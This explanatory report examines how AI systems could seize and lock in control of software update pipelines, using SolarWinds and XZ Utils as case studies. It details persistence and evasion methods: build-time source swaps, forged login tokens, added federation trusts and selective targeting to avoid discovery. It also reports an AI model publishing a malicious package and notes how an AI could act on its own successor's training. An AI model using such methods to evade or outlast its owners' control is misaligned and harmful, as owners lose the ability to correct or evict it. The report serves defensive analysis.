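# AI control of software update pipelines and the risk of lock-in

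## How software updates reach machines, and what lock-in would mean

A software update replaces some of the code on a computer with a newer version. Phones, cars, hospital scanners and the servers behind websites all take updates, usually automatically, because security holes tend to stay open when people have to install the fixes themselves. Updates reach these machines through an update pipeline, which builds the source code into software, signs it, distributes it and installs it. Whoever controls the pipeline can change the software on every machine that installs its updates.

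Criminals and intelligence services have exploited software update pipelines for years. More recently, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a shell, a browser or a code repository, have begun to write and release software. In 2026 an AI model published a malicious package to a public registry, and in a separate incident agents held administrator rights on a package server. If an AI system controlled a large pipeline against the owners' wishes, what could it change, how fast, and could people take the pipeline back? The answers depend on how pipelines work, so we begin with an update in which nothing goes wrong.

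### One update, step by step

To make a small fix to a program in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, a programmer edits the source code and submits the change to a repository that keeps every past version. Anyone with write access can do this, and so can the repository's administrators and the staff of the company that hosts it. The usual safeguard is that a second person reviews the change and approves it.

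SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security guidelines that the software industry agreed on. Its *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists ways to get around code review. One person may control two accounts and approve their own work. A robot account may be allowed to submit generated files that nobody reads. An administrator can switch off the review rule, push a change, and switch the rule back on. SLSA cites real incidents, including one in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor, and another in which intruders broke into the code server of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes. The guidelines have no remedy for a reviewer who approves a change without reading it or is fooled by a clever one.

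Next, a build server turns the source into the file that machines will run. Reviewers have read the source but not this file, so anyone who controls the build server can add something that no reviewer saw. Anyone who controls a component that the build pulls in can do the same, and there are many such components. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites a measurement that open-source components make up about 80 per cent of the code in a typical codebase. A later step can check the file's provenance, a signed record of which source, instructions and build server produced it. A verifier compares the record with the expected values and rejects a file that came from, for example, a copied repository or an experimental branch. The record offers little protection if the build job can write its own, so at the stricter levels of SLSA, a separate control system that the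 job cannot access generates and signs it.

In Debian, the package's maintainer signs the upload. The archive checks that signature against a list of maintainers' keys, then removes it. According to the manual of APT, the tool that installs Debian packages, the archive next computes a checksum for each package, a short value that changes if the file changes. It lists these checksums in an index, puts the index's own checksum in a file named Release, and signs Release with the archive's key. One signature therefore covers the whole archive. Whoever runs the master server or holds the archive key can alter any package and still produce a valid signature. The scheme does not defend against a compromise of either, according to the manual.

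Copies of the archive then go to servers around the world, called mirrors. If a mirror's operator tampers with a package, the altered file no longer matches its checksum, and the operator has no key to sign a new Release file. These checks don't stop the operator from handing out an old copy with a known security hole. Kalu and Davis count this replay of stale packages among the attacks on distribution.

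Finally, the downstream machine fetches the Release file, checks its signature against a key already on disk, checks the package against its checksum, and installs the package. Debian packages can carry scripts that run during installation with full administrator rights. These scripts run after the pipeline's last check and before the program starts, so a malicious script can act before any safeguard that monitors the running program takes effect.

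### What a valid signature proves

A software publisher signs code with a secret key and gives everyone a matching public key, which can only check signatures. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a valid signature establishes that nobody has modified the code since it was signed and identifies who controlled the code at that moment. It doesn't show what the code does. A signature is still valid if a thief made it with a stolen signing key, or if an honest publisher signed a file that its build server had altered without the publisher's knowledge.

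According to APT's manual, trusting Debian's archive means trusting its maintainer, not trusting that every package in it is free of malicious code. Attackers exploit this difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes supply-chain attacks as intrusions in which malicious code arrives signed, through the trusted channel, and runs with whatever privileges the legitimate software had.

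Signing is still useful. Kalu and Davis point out that a checksum shows a file is intact but not who made it, whereas a signature shows who signed the file and stays with it through mirrors, company caches and disks carried by hand into isolated networks. Signing therefore limits who could have released a bad update. But an AI system that can get the rightful signer to sign could still release one without forging a signature. That is one reason some signing systems require two or more people to approve each signature, and why The Update Framework, an update system built to survive stolen keys, divides authority among several keys and provides for replacing them.

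### Changing a program, and changing who has access

Most updates change programs. Some also change access control, the rules and credentials that determine who may read, change, approve or release something. A credential is a password, token or key that proves a right of access. An ordinary update can change access by adding a user account or administrator, making the machine accept an extra key, or giving it a new address from which to fetch updates.

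A harmless case from early February 2021 shows how easily an update can change where machines look for later updates. A routine update to Raspberry Pi OS, the operating system of a cheap computer popular in schools, added a Microsoft signing key and update address to the machines that ran it. In *Microsoft repo and key are automatically added to Raspberry Pis*, Geerling (2021) describes noticing the unfamiliar repository during a normal upgrade. The purpose was to make Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, easy to install. The update did not install the editor, but from then on each machine contacted Microsoft's server whenever it looked for updates. The code behind the change did not appear in the public repository until days after machines had received it. Owners who objected had to delete two files by hand, because the update had not added a program they could uninstall.

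This is normal practice on a smaller scale. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code on Linux*, the editor's package also installs an update address and a signing key so that later versions arrive automatically.

Access changes can outlast the program that made them. An uninstaller deletes a package's files, but an account, an entry in a list of accepted keys or an administrator's role in a cloud service is a separate record, often on a separate machine. Developers sometimes leave these records in place deliberately. Linux marks a file's owner with a number, and if the system deletes an account and later reuses its number, the new account inherits the old one's files. For this reason, a contributor to Debian's *Bug#228692* (2018) argued that packages should never remove accounts they have created. Debian's *fails to purge*, a form report to package maintainers, gives the apparent consensus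 as locking such accounts and keeping them.

An intruder who has added an account can log back in soon after the clean-up and reinstall whatever the owners removed. An intruder who has replaced the update address or the accepted keys has done more harm, because the machine will no longer check the publisher's address for a repair, or will reject the repair's signature.

Companies also control their laptops and phones through device-management services such as Microsoft Intune, which bypass most of the pipeline. An administrator at one console can install programs, run scripts, change settings or erase devices. An erase command requires no source code or build, and a device carries it out because the company has enrolled it. After a cyberattack on the medical technology firm Stryker in March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's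 approval for high-impact actions. Its examples included wiping devices, deploying scripts and changing administrators' roles, so one console can be used both to change programs and to decide who else may change them. WaterISAC, a service that passes security warnings to water utilities, adds that attackers continue to favour legitimate credentials over methods that are easier to detect.

### What lock-in means here

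Lock-in is a state in which those who should hold control can no longer regain it at a cost they can bear.

Writers on the long-term future apply the term "lock-in" to whole societies, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why it is hard to define. If lock-in means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes a regime whose rulers could change course but never will, which is one of the central cases people have in mind. Defining lock-in from the point of view of the rightful holders of the update keys avoids this problem, because a hospital that has lost its keys to an AI system is equally locked out whether the system cannot return them or will not.

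Whether machines are locked in depends largely on how much work it would take to recover them. With physical access, people can nearly always recover an ordinary computer by wiping the disk and installing clean software. If that takes half an hour, 10,000 machines take 5,000 hours, or about five weeks for 25 technicians. This would be a serious disruption for a large company, but it would survive. Recovery would be much harder for millions of devices in places that nobody visits, or for any fleet whose only source of replacement software is the compromised pipeline.

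An outage, even one that stops very many machines, falls short of lock-in because the owners still hold the keys and accounts and can end the outage by repairing the machines. A breach, in which an outsider gains access that the owners did not grant, becomes lock-in only if the owners cannot find and revoke that access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside an AI company as a condition in which people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This is closer to lock-in, but a company might recover from it within hours.

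Economists usually use "lock-in" to mean commercial dependence. In W. Brian Arthur's model, people stay with a technology partly because others use it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts this to AI with the formula U = P/C + rn, where U is the benefit to one user, P the quality of the results, C the effort needed to get them, n the number of adopters and r the extra benefit that each adopter brings. As n grows, rn can keep users from leaving even while P falls. A firm stuck with an expensive software vendor is in a similar position. It pays too much, but the vendor is subject to contracts and courts, and the firm can leave if it pays to switch. Still, dependence can lead to a worse problem, the loss of control. The same paper argues that heavy delegation erodes people's ability to evaluate results, which they would need to notice that they had lost control.

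### Three ways an AI system could hold a pipeline

The simplest way for an AI system to gain control of updates is for the owners to give it a release role. They create an account for it and let it merge code, start builds or approve updates, because it is quick and can work at any hour. Such an account is a more capable version of the robot accounts in SLSA's list, and the same remedy applies, which is to have two people review every change, including those a robot wrote. Control is also easiest to restore in this case, because the owners know which account to close, provided the system has not created others.

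An AI system could also take credentials that nobody meant it to have. Build environments often contain tokens and keys, and SLSA describes malicious install scripts that search for them, send them elsewhere and use them to publish more packages. An agent with a shell in that environment could read the same files. The owners would first have to notice that something was wrong. Then, with no list of what the system had taken, they would have to replace every credential it might have reached.

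The AI system can also be the product being updated. If a coding agent has permission to run commands on a million customers' machines and its developer ships a new model, the agent could behave differently on all of them the next day. The agent needs no signing key, because the legitimate pipeline delivers the new model. Reviewers cannot help much, because they can read a change to source code but not a change to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system inside its developer's company has write access to the codebase, and perhaps to its own training and evaluation, which would let it shape its successor. Customers can go back to an earlier version only if the developer still offers one. In developers' published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for widening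 a deployment before an audit but none for narrowing it. The paper acknowledges that companies may have appointed someone internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

### How fast an update spreads

A simple model gives a sense of how much time people would have. Suppose machines update at random moments with a mean delay T, and that a machine's chance of updating in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already waited. The share of machines still untouched then shrinks at the constant rate 1/T, so that e^(−t/T) of them remain after time t. The share reached is

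1 − e^(−t/T)

With T = 24 hours, a release reaches about 4 per cent of machines after one hour, half after around 17 hours, 63 per cent after a day and 99.9 per cent after a week. In a fleet of a million machines, some 40,000 receive it in the first hour.

Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute monitoring delay in public accounts of AI developers' controls, and ask whether that is short enough given how fast agents act. The share of machines an update reaches in 30 minutes depends heavily on T. It is 2 per cent if T is a day and 39 per cent if T is an hour.

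Repairs follow the same curve, as long as machines still accept them. If the publisher replaces a bad release after one day, with T again at 24 hours, the release will already have reached 63 per cent of machines. One day after the replacement, 23 per cent of the fleet still runs the bad release, and after a week fewer than one machine in a thousand does. But if the bad release also changed the update address, it stays on 63 per cent of machines until somebody finds another way to update them.

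In real fleets, some machines update faster than in the model and others more slowly. A management console can push a change to every connected device at once. Build servers may download components again on each run, and Kalu and Davis note that machines start a significant share of all registry downloads without a human involved. Other machines get updates later because many publishers use a staged rollout, which sends a release to a small group of machines first and to the rest only after checks. Mirrors and company caches lag behind the registry. Some organisations refuse any version until it has been public for a set number of days, which shifts their whole curve to the right. Some laptops go unused for long periods, and a few machines never update.

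The model also treats all machines alike, which may be its largest omission. If the 4 per cent of machines updated in the first hour include another publisher's build server, the bad code can enter that publisher's products and spread through their updates as well.

### Four questions for every incident

Compromised updates, failed updates and AI agents that overstep look quite different from one another, and four questions make them comparable.

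Incidents differ in what authority the intruder, faulty release or AI agent gained first, and in which permissions changed after that. The initial authority may be as little as one maintainer's password. The difference between programs and access control matters most when looking at the later changes, because an incident in which no permissions changed usually ends when good software is back on the machines.

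Time unnoticed runs from the first unauthorised change until someone able to act recognises it. Time exposed is the period during which machines could download the bad release, and it can be far shorter. Intruders may have access to a build server for months before they ship anything, and a registry may withdraw a malicious package within hours while the credentials the package stole stay in use.

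The last question is how people restored good software and rightful access. Much depends on whether this recovery path relied on the compromised system. A warning sent by email is of little use if the intruder reads the mailbox, and a broken updater cannot deliver a repair. People then need a separate channel, which has often meant a telephone and a technician with a USB stick.

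## SolarWinds, 2020: a signed update that led to forged identities

Orion is a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. It has to reach many machines, so administrators commonly give it accounts with very broad rights. In spring 2020 its publisher, the Texas company SolarWinds, released updates in which intruders had hidden a backdoor, code that lets an outsider send commands to a machine. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The clean-up took months, mainly because the intruders had then changed who could log in to their victims' systems.

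### From first entry to discovery

The intruders entered SolarWinds' development systems on 4 September 2019, according to company findings reported by Krebs on Security (2021). In October SolarWinds unknowingly released a version of Orion containing some of their code, which did no harm. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes this as an apparent test of whether the intruders could insert code into the company's builds. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the tests ran through November, while ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* reports that they started in December, which does not fit the October release.

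The intruders began inserting the working backdoor into Orion builds on 20 February 2020. The security company FireEye established in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that SolarWinds signed several backdoored updates between March and May and posted them on its website. Customers expected the usual bug fixes and performance improvements. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment, and nobody at the company had noticed them by then.

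FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. On 12 December 2020, SolarWinds learned of the attack. The next day FireEye published its findings, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion.

### How the backdoor passed source review and signing

The security company CrowdStrike examined a SolarWinds build server and found Sunspot, the tool that had done the tampering. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes it in detail. Once a second, Sunspot searched the running programs for MsBuild, a Microsoft tool that turns source code into finished software. When it found a copy, it read from the computer's memory which project MsBuild was building. If the project was Orion, Sunspot backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a version containing the backdoor before the compiler read it. When the build finished, Sunspot restored the original.

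A failed build would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause, so the intruders tried to avoid one. Sunspot replaced the source file only if its checksum matched an expected value, and the inserted code turned off compiler warnings around itself. The intruders could also signal Sunspot to stop cleanly, because killing it halfway through a swap could have left altered source code on the server.

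Reviewers missed the backdoor because it was never in the repository. Its source code existed only on the build server, and only while a build was running. SolarWinds signed the file after the backdoor had been added, so the signature was genuine and customers' machines accepted the update.

Stricter signing rules would not have helped, because even if several people had to approve each signature, they would all have approved the same file. The build would probably have passed a provenance check too, since it started from the right source on the right server. Building the same source on an independent machine and comparing the two results, a method known as reproducible builds, would have had a better chance of catching the swap.

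The swap may also explain why earlier warnings came to nothing, since engineers searching the source code would have found nothing wrong. According to WIRED's account, excerpted by beSpacific in *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, Justice Department investigators contacted SolarWinds about suspicious activity and pointed to a specific file. The company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and after some weeks the conversation stopped. SolarWinds has also acknowledged two customer reports that it now thinks may have been connected to the hack. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause.

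### 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders pursued about 100

About 18,000 customers installed a backdoored update, but the hackers pursued far fewer of them. The news site CyberScoop puts the number at nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies, or 0.6 per cent of those who installed the update. SecurityWeek gives a few hundred, but it uses a looser test, counting customers who received further malicious tools. Early coverage tended to treat all 18,000 as victims of a break-in. For example, the news report reproduced in Vumetric's *SolarWinds releases known attack timeline* (2020) has the hackers "romping through" some 18,000 customer servers.

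The intruders could choose which victims to pursue because the backdoor reported to them before it acted on a network. FireEye's analysis shows that it first lay dormant for 12 to 14 days, so an administrator would be unlikely to connect any odd behaviour with the update. It then checked for security software and held off if it found certain products. Next it looked up a domain name that contained the victim's network name in encoded form. The reply could shut the backdoor down for good or direct it to a second server for instructions.

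This selection did a lot for concealment. Suppose that each network in which the intruders were active had a 1 per cent chance of noticing them, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* networks notices is then

0.99^n

That comes to about one in three for 109 networks and effectively zero for 18,000. The 1 per cent is invented, and some real victims were more alert than others, but almost any plausible figure gives the same contrast.

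The intruders were also careful in the networks they entered. They often used separate servers for each victim, rented them in the victim's country and gave them names copied from the victim's machines. This takes skilled labour, and SolarWinds described the attack as narrow and manually executed. An AI system able to do this work by itself could pursue many more of the 18,000. But each additional network would add to the risk of discovery, so an AI system trying to stay hidden would have the same reason to be selective.

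### Forged logins and altered trust

Many organisations keep the master list of staff accounts on their own servers and rent email and file storage from a cloud service such as Microsoft 365. So that staff don't need a second password, the cloud service relies on the organisation's login server, an arrangement called federation. An employee logs in to that server and receives a token, a short signed statement of who they are. The cloud service admits whoever presents a token with a valid signature, without receiving the password. Anyone who holds the key that signs tokens can therefore forge logins, just as anyone who holds a publisher's signing key can forge updates.

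Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) describes how the intruders got from Orion to that key. The backdoor gave them a foothold on the Orion server, and from there they gained administrator rights on the victim's network. Anyone with administrator rights on the login server could copy the token-signing key from that server's storage or memory. With a copy, the intruders could write tokens on their own computers for any user, valid for as long as they liked. *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (Burns, McWhirt and colleagues, 2021) explains that the intruders needed neither the user's password nor the code from the user's phone.

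A forged token let the intruders use existing permissions. To make their access last, they forged tokens for administrators and used those to change the cloud service's settings.

One change the intruders made was to add keys to existing cloud applications, usually ones that already had permission to read mail. A program that archives company email, for example, has its own identity and permissions in the cloud, and it logs in with a key or password without a person present. With an added key, the intruders could log in as that program and read whatever it could read, and their activity looked like the program's normal traffic. In some cases they also gave an application more permissions. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* adds that they sometimes created a new application, used it to alter an existing one, and then deleted the new one, possibly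 to hide their activity.

In some networks, the intruders also altered the federation itself. They added their own login server to the list that the cloud service trusted, or changed an existing entry so that it accepted tokens signed with their certificate. They then no longer needed the stolen key, and could keep signing tokens with their own even if the victim replaced its token-signing key. This was much like changing the update address and accepted keys on a downstream machine, except that the change determined whose tokens the cloud service accepted as proof of a user's identity. According to an advisory from the U.S. Department of Defense, the security of federated logins depends directly on the organisation's own login systems, so once those are compromised, the cloud service can no longer safely trust them.

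| What the intruders held | What the cloud service checked | What would end the access |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token-signing key | That the organisation's key had signed the token | A new token-signing key, and cancelling tokens already in use |
| A key added to an application | That the key was on the application's list | Deleting the added key |
| An added or altered federation trust | That a login server on the trusted list had signed the token | Removing or correcting the entry |

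None of these checks involves Orion. The cloud service's directory stores the list of an application's keys and the list of trusted login servers, so deleting the backdoor from the Orion server does not change either list. When somebody presents a listed key, the service looks up the identity it belongs to, confirms that this identity may read mail, and returns the mail. The service cannot detect that the key was added through a backdoor that the owners have since removed.

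The intruders evidently understood this, because FireEye found that they routinely deleted their own backdoors once they had legitimate remote access. By 15 December 2020, several companies had together redirected the internet address that the backdoor contacted, which disabled it everywhere at once. But CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) warned that infections would probably continue wherever the intruders had already moved past that first contact. CISA also lists Orion version 2020.2.1 as free of the backdoor. A customer who upgraded to it before the discovery would have unknowingly removed the backdoor, but any key the intruders had added in the cloud would have kept working.

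CISA advised victims in this position to treat the whole identity system as compromised, since repairing single servers or accounts would probably not remove the intruders. The security firm Volexity had already learned this at a think tank, where its investigators removed a group that they later linked to the same operation. The group soon returned through a backdoor it had planted three years earlier. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," the investigator Steven Adair says, as quoted in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023).

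### The unfamiliar phone at FireEye

Staff logging in to FireEye's network from outside needed a password and a code sent to a registered phone. The intruders had one employee's username and password, and tried to register their own phone in that employee's name. According to the blogger r-dube's *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), which draws on reports by Politico and Yahoo News, an automated alert went to both the employee and the security team. The employee told the team that the phone wasn't theirs.

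The alert could easily have been ignored. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that such registrations are common whenever a popular new phone comes out. Staff followed this one up anyway in late November 2020, and over the following weeks more than 100 employees worked on the investigation, which led them to Orion. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response arm, told Bloomberg Law that they went through 50,000 lines of code before establishing that it contained a backdoor (*FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack*, 2020).

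The notice worked because it reached the one person who knew whether the employee had bought a new phone. The password was correct and the Orion update had a valid signature, so the usual technical checks gave no reason for alarm. The notice also came from the login system and did not depend on Orion. The published accounts do not specify how it was delivered, which matters because Microsoft found that the intruders often read the mail of key IT and security staff at other victims.

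Notices of this sort also miss some intrusions, because they appear only if the intruder has to register something. In a separate intrusion that Volexity attributed to the same group, the intruders stole the secret key behind the second login step and used it to create a pass that the mail system accepted. They did not need to add a phone, so there was no registration to report.

### Evicting the intruders

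In its emergency order of 13 December, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, after copying the server's memory as evidence if they had the skills. It also told them to wait for further guidance before using any repair from SolarWinds, the company whose build process had produced the backdoor. By early January, the National Security Agency had examined a later version and verified that the known malicious code was gone, and CISA made that version the minimum for any agency that wanted to keep using Orion.

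How much else an agency had to do depended on how far the intruders had got. If forensic work showed that the backdoor had made only its first contact, the agency could rebuild Orion, change every credential it had used and go back to work. If there were signs of further activity, it had to assume that the intruders held the network. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), issued in May, was written for this second situation. It required agencies to plan the eviction over a separate channel, to work out which systems trusted which accounts, and then to take these steps in order:

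1. Disconnect the network from the internet. CISA expected this to last three to five days.
2. Reset the account whose key protects the internal login tickets of a Windows network. Staff had to do this twice, because Windows remembers the previous key as well as the current one.
3. Remove the known malware, then check the software on routers and other network devices against the manufacturers' checksums and reload clean copies where possible.
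4. Cancel every registered login device that looks suspicious or that nobody can account for.
5. Rebuild the machines that the intruders altered.
6. Take back control of the account directory and the login server, using separate administrator accounts and dedicated workstations.
7. Change the passwords and keys of administrators, ordinary users, automated services and network devices.
8. Cut the connection between the organisation's own login system and the cloud, remove unauthorised trusts, secure the cloud administrators' accounts and only then cancel all existing cloud tokens.
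9. Restart all servers and workstations, and verify that every step is complete.

CISA insisted on this order of steps with little explanation, but some of the reasons are easy to infer. If staff type a new password on an infected machine, the intruders can steal it, so rebuilding has to come before the general password change. Cancelling tokens achieves little while an intruder still has administrator access and can issue new ones.

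The steps also depend on resources outside the compromised login system, because the intruders could forge the proof that an account's user was the rightful administrator. The victims could fall back on physical possession of their servers, clean software from manufacturers and a cloud service whose operator was still on their side. An AI system that held the token-signing key but controlled none of these could be evicted in the same way, with similar effort. If the cloud operator had lost control of its own directory, its customers would have had far less to fall back on.

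Even after removing the intruders completely, an organisation might not be able to tell everything they had done. Standard Microsoft 365 licences kept audit records for 90 days, so on 13 December 2020 the records went back only to mid-September, but some of the backdoored updates had been out since March. An application's owners could still see which keys it accepted, but they might have no record of who had added them or when. In some networks, Microsoft could not determine how the intruders had obtained the token-signing key. CISA also found that the group had entered some networks by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator credentials, so an organisation that had never installed Orion could not rule out a break-in.

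CISA was also worried about SolarWinds' own code. The intruders had had long access to Orion's code and build process, and CISA thought they were probably well placed to find unrelated flaws that removing the backdoor would not fix. Agencies therefore had to send CISA an estimate of the risk that remained after they evicted the intruders. They had to finish the work by 16 July 2021, seven months after the discovery, or within 90 days of finding follow-on activity.

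### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

The intruders first entered SolarWinds' development environment, and through the company's updates they gained the broad rights that Orion had on customers' networks. There they copied token-signing keys, added keys to cloud applications and changed which login servers the cloud service trusted.

The attackers first entered SolarWinds' systems on 4 September 2019, and the company learned of the attack 465 days later, on 12 December 2020. The first known unauthorised change to the product, a test made in October 2019, went unnoticed for about 14 months. The backdoor itself was inserted on 20 February 2020 and went unnoticed for 296 days. FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, found it after an employee said that a phone registered to their account was not theirs.

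Owners regained control by disconnecting Orion, rebuilding machines from trusted sources, and replacing keys and trust settings. CISA and outside specialists guided the work, and the NSA checked SolarWinds' fix.

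## XZ Utils, 2024: a contributor who earned the right to release

XZ Utils is a small set of free programs for compressing files. Its owner gave the attacker access, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had to break in. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and became a maintainer, someone who may change the source and publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The name is presumably a pseudonym, and the public still does not know who was behind it.

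XZ Utils is obscure, but a great deal of Linux software depends on it. Its users include the Linux kernel and the programs that install packages on Debian and Red Hat systems (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques*). Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 without pay. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) suggests it was an appealing target because it was a hobby project with a single developer, little traffic and about ten active people in its chat channel.

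### From first patch to release manager

The programmer Russ Cox assembled most of the known dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. More small fixes followed, and Collin began merging them early in 2022.

That April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four patches. By June the complaints were about Collin himself. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and pointed out that he was unpaid. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically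 a co-maintainer already".

Many of the email addresses behind this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

Jia Tan's authority then grew in steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub, the code-hosting site | Nothing by itself, but maintainer access requires it |
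| 30 November 2022 | A share in the project's contact address | Receiving bug reports that had gone to Collin alone |
| 30 December 2022 at the latest | Commit access | Changing the source directly |
| 18 March 2023 | A first release, version 5.4.2 | Building and signing what distributions download |
| 20 March 2023 | The contact role at OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Receiving the faults that Google's tests found |
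| 7 July 2023 | A change to those outside tests | Switching off a feature that the backdoor later needed |
| 19 January 2024 | The project's website | Controlling the page that visitors saw |

Przymus and Durieux date some steps differently. By their account, Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022 and made a first release the next day. Either way, Jia Tan could publish releases for about a year before publishing a malicious one.

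Trust in Jia Tan at XZ Utils carried over to OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs malformed input to find faults. When Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to stop testing one feature of XZ Utils, an automated account checked that the request came from a listed contact with a history of contributions and labelled it ready to merge. A person at Google quickly approved it. According to Lins and colleagues, a Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests. Hans Jansen, another apparent newcomer, had contributed the excluded feature and returned in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

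Jia Tan's work was mostly good. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports more than 500 patches across several projects. Przymus and Durieux counted only eight malicious commits and found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code. Such work keeps an account active and attracts little scrutiny. Collin later reviewed the commits one by one. In notes published on Tukaani, the project's own site, he marked most of them "OK", sometimes with a complaint about style.

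### Why readers of the source missed the backdoor

An open-source project usually publishes its source code both in a repository and, with each release, as an archive file that distributions such as Debian download and build. In older projects the two rarely match exactly, because maintainers add generated build scripts to the archive so it compiles on many kinds of machine.

Jia Tan split the backdoor between the project's repository and its release archive. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of it to the repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, and a note in the repository had long explained that many were made by hand and had no more readable source. The files did nothing without a script that unpacked them and added their contents to the program. That script was only in the release archive, which Jia Tan published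 the next day as version 5.6.0.

Someone reading the repository would have found some opaque test files but not the script that turned them into a backdoor. Comparing the repository with the release archive would have revealed the script, but among several harmless ones that maintainers routinely add when preparing a release. Few people made such comparisons. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 came from the archive that the hosting site automatically generates as an exact copy of the repository, and the team could not identify the source of the code for another 9.

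The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and manages a machine's services. Systemd, in turn, loaded the XZ library. Once loaded, the hidden code replaced a function that checks login signatures. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

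Signing offered no protection because Jia Tan had permission to release and used their own key. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, a statement by Collin, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored archives.

### Thompson's compiler

Forty years earlier, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. It exploits the fact that compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a machine can run, are themselves produced by earlier compilers.

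He first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted that, so he added a second alteration, which inserted both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and could then delete every trace from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would get a compromised compiler, and anyone who rebuilt the login program would get the backdoor.

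People normally get rid of bad software by rebuilding it from source they have inspected. With Thompson's compiler, rebuilding would put the backdoor back. Jia Tan's backdoor did not reproduce itself in this way.

### What reproducible builds prove

A reproducible build produces the same file, bit for bit, whenever anyone builds the same source with the same tools and settings. If people who build it independently get matching files, none of their machines added something the others did not. Comparing builds this way could have exposed the swapped source file at SolarWinds.

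Comparing independent builds assumes that everyone starts from good source code and that their tools do not share a flaw. XZ Utils violated the first assumption because, as Lins and colleagues point out, every builder would have started from the same bad archive and produced the same backdoor. Thompson's compiler would violate the second, because if everyone used it, all their files would match and all would be compromised.

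Lins and colleagues suggest generating archives automatically from instructions in the repository, or building directly from the repository. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March 2024, and Alpine Linux rebuilt its package from there with its own build scripts. If distributions had done this from the start, Jia Tan would have had to put the missing script in public view, which would have raised the risk of discovery by an amount that is hard to judge. But nobody objected to another of Jia Tan's changes in the repository, a stray full stop in a build file that disabled a security feature.

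### What diverse double-compiling proves

Thompson's attack calls for a different check, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed. It needs a second compiler, preferably from an unrelated source. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. Write T(s) for the file that T produces from s. In the simplest case, where A was built from s by an earlier copy of itself, the check is:

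X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

Is Y identical to A?

X will differ from A because T generates machine code differently. But X comes from the same source, s, so it should behave as s prescribes. When X compiles s again, the output, Y, should be identical to A if A has not been tampered with. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y will lack it and the two files will differ.

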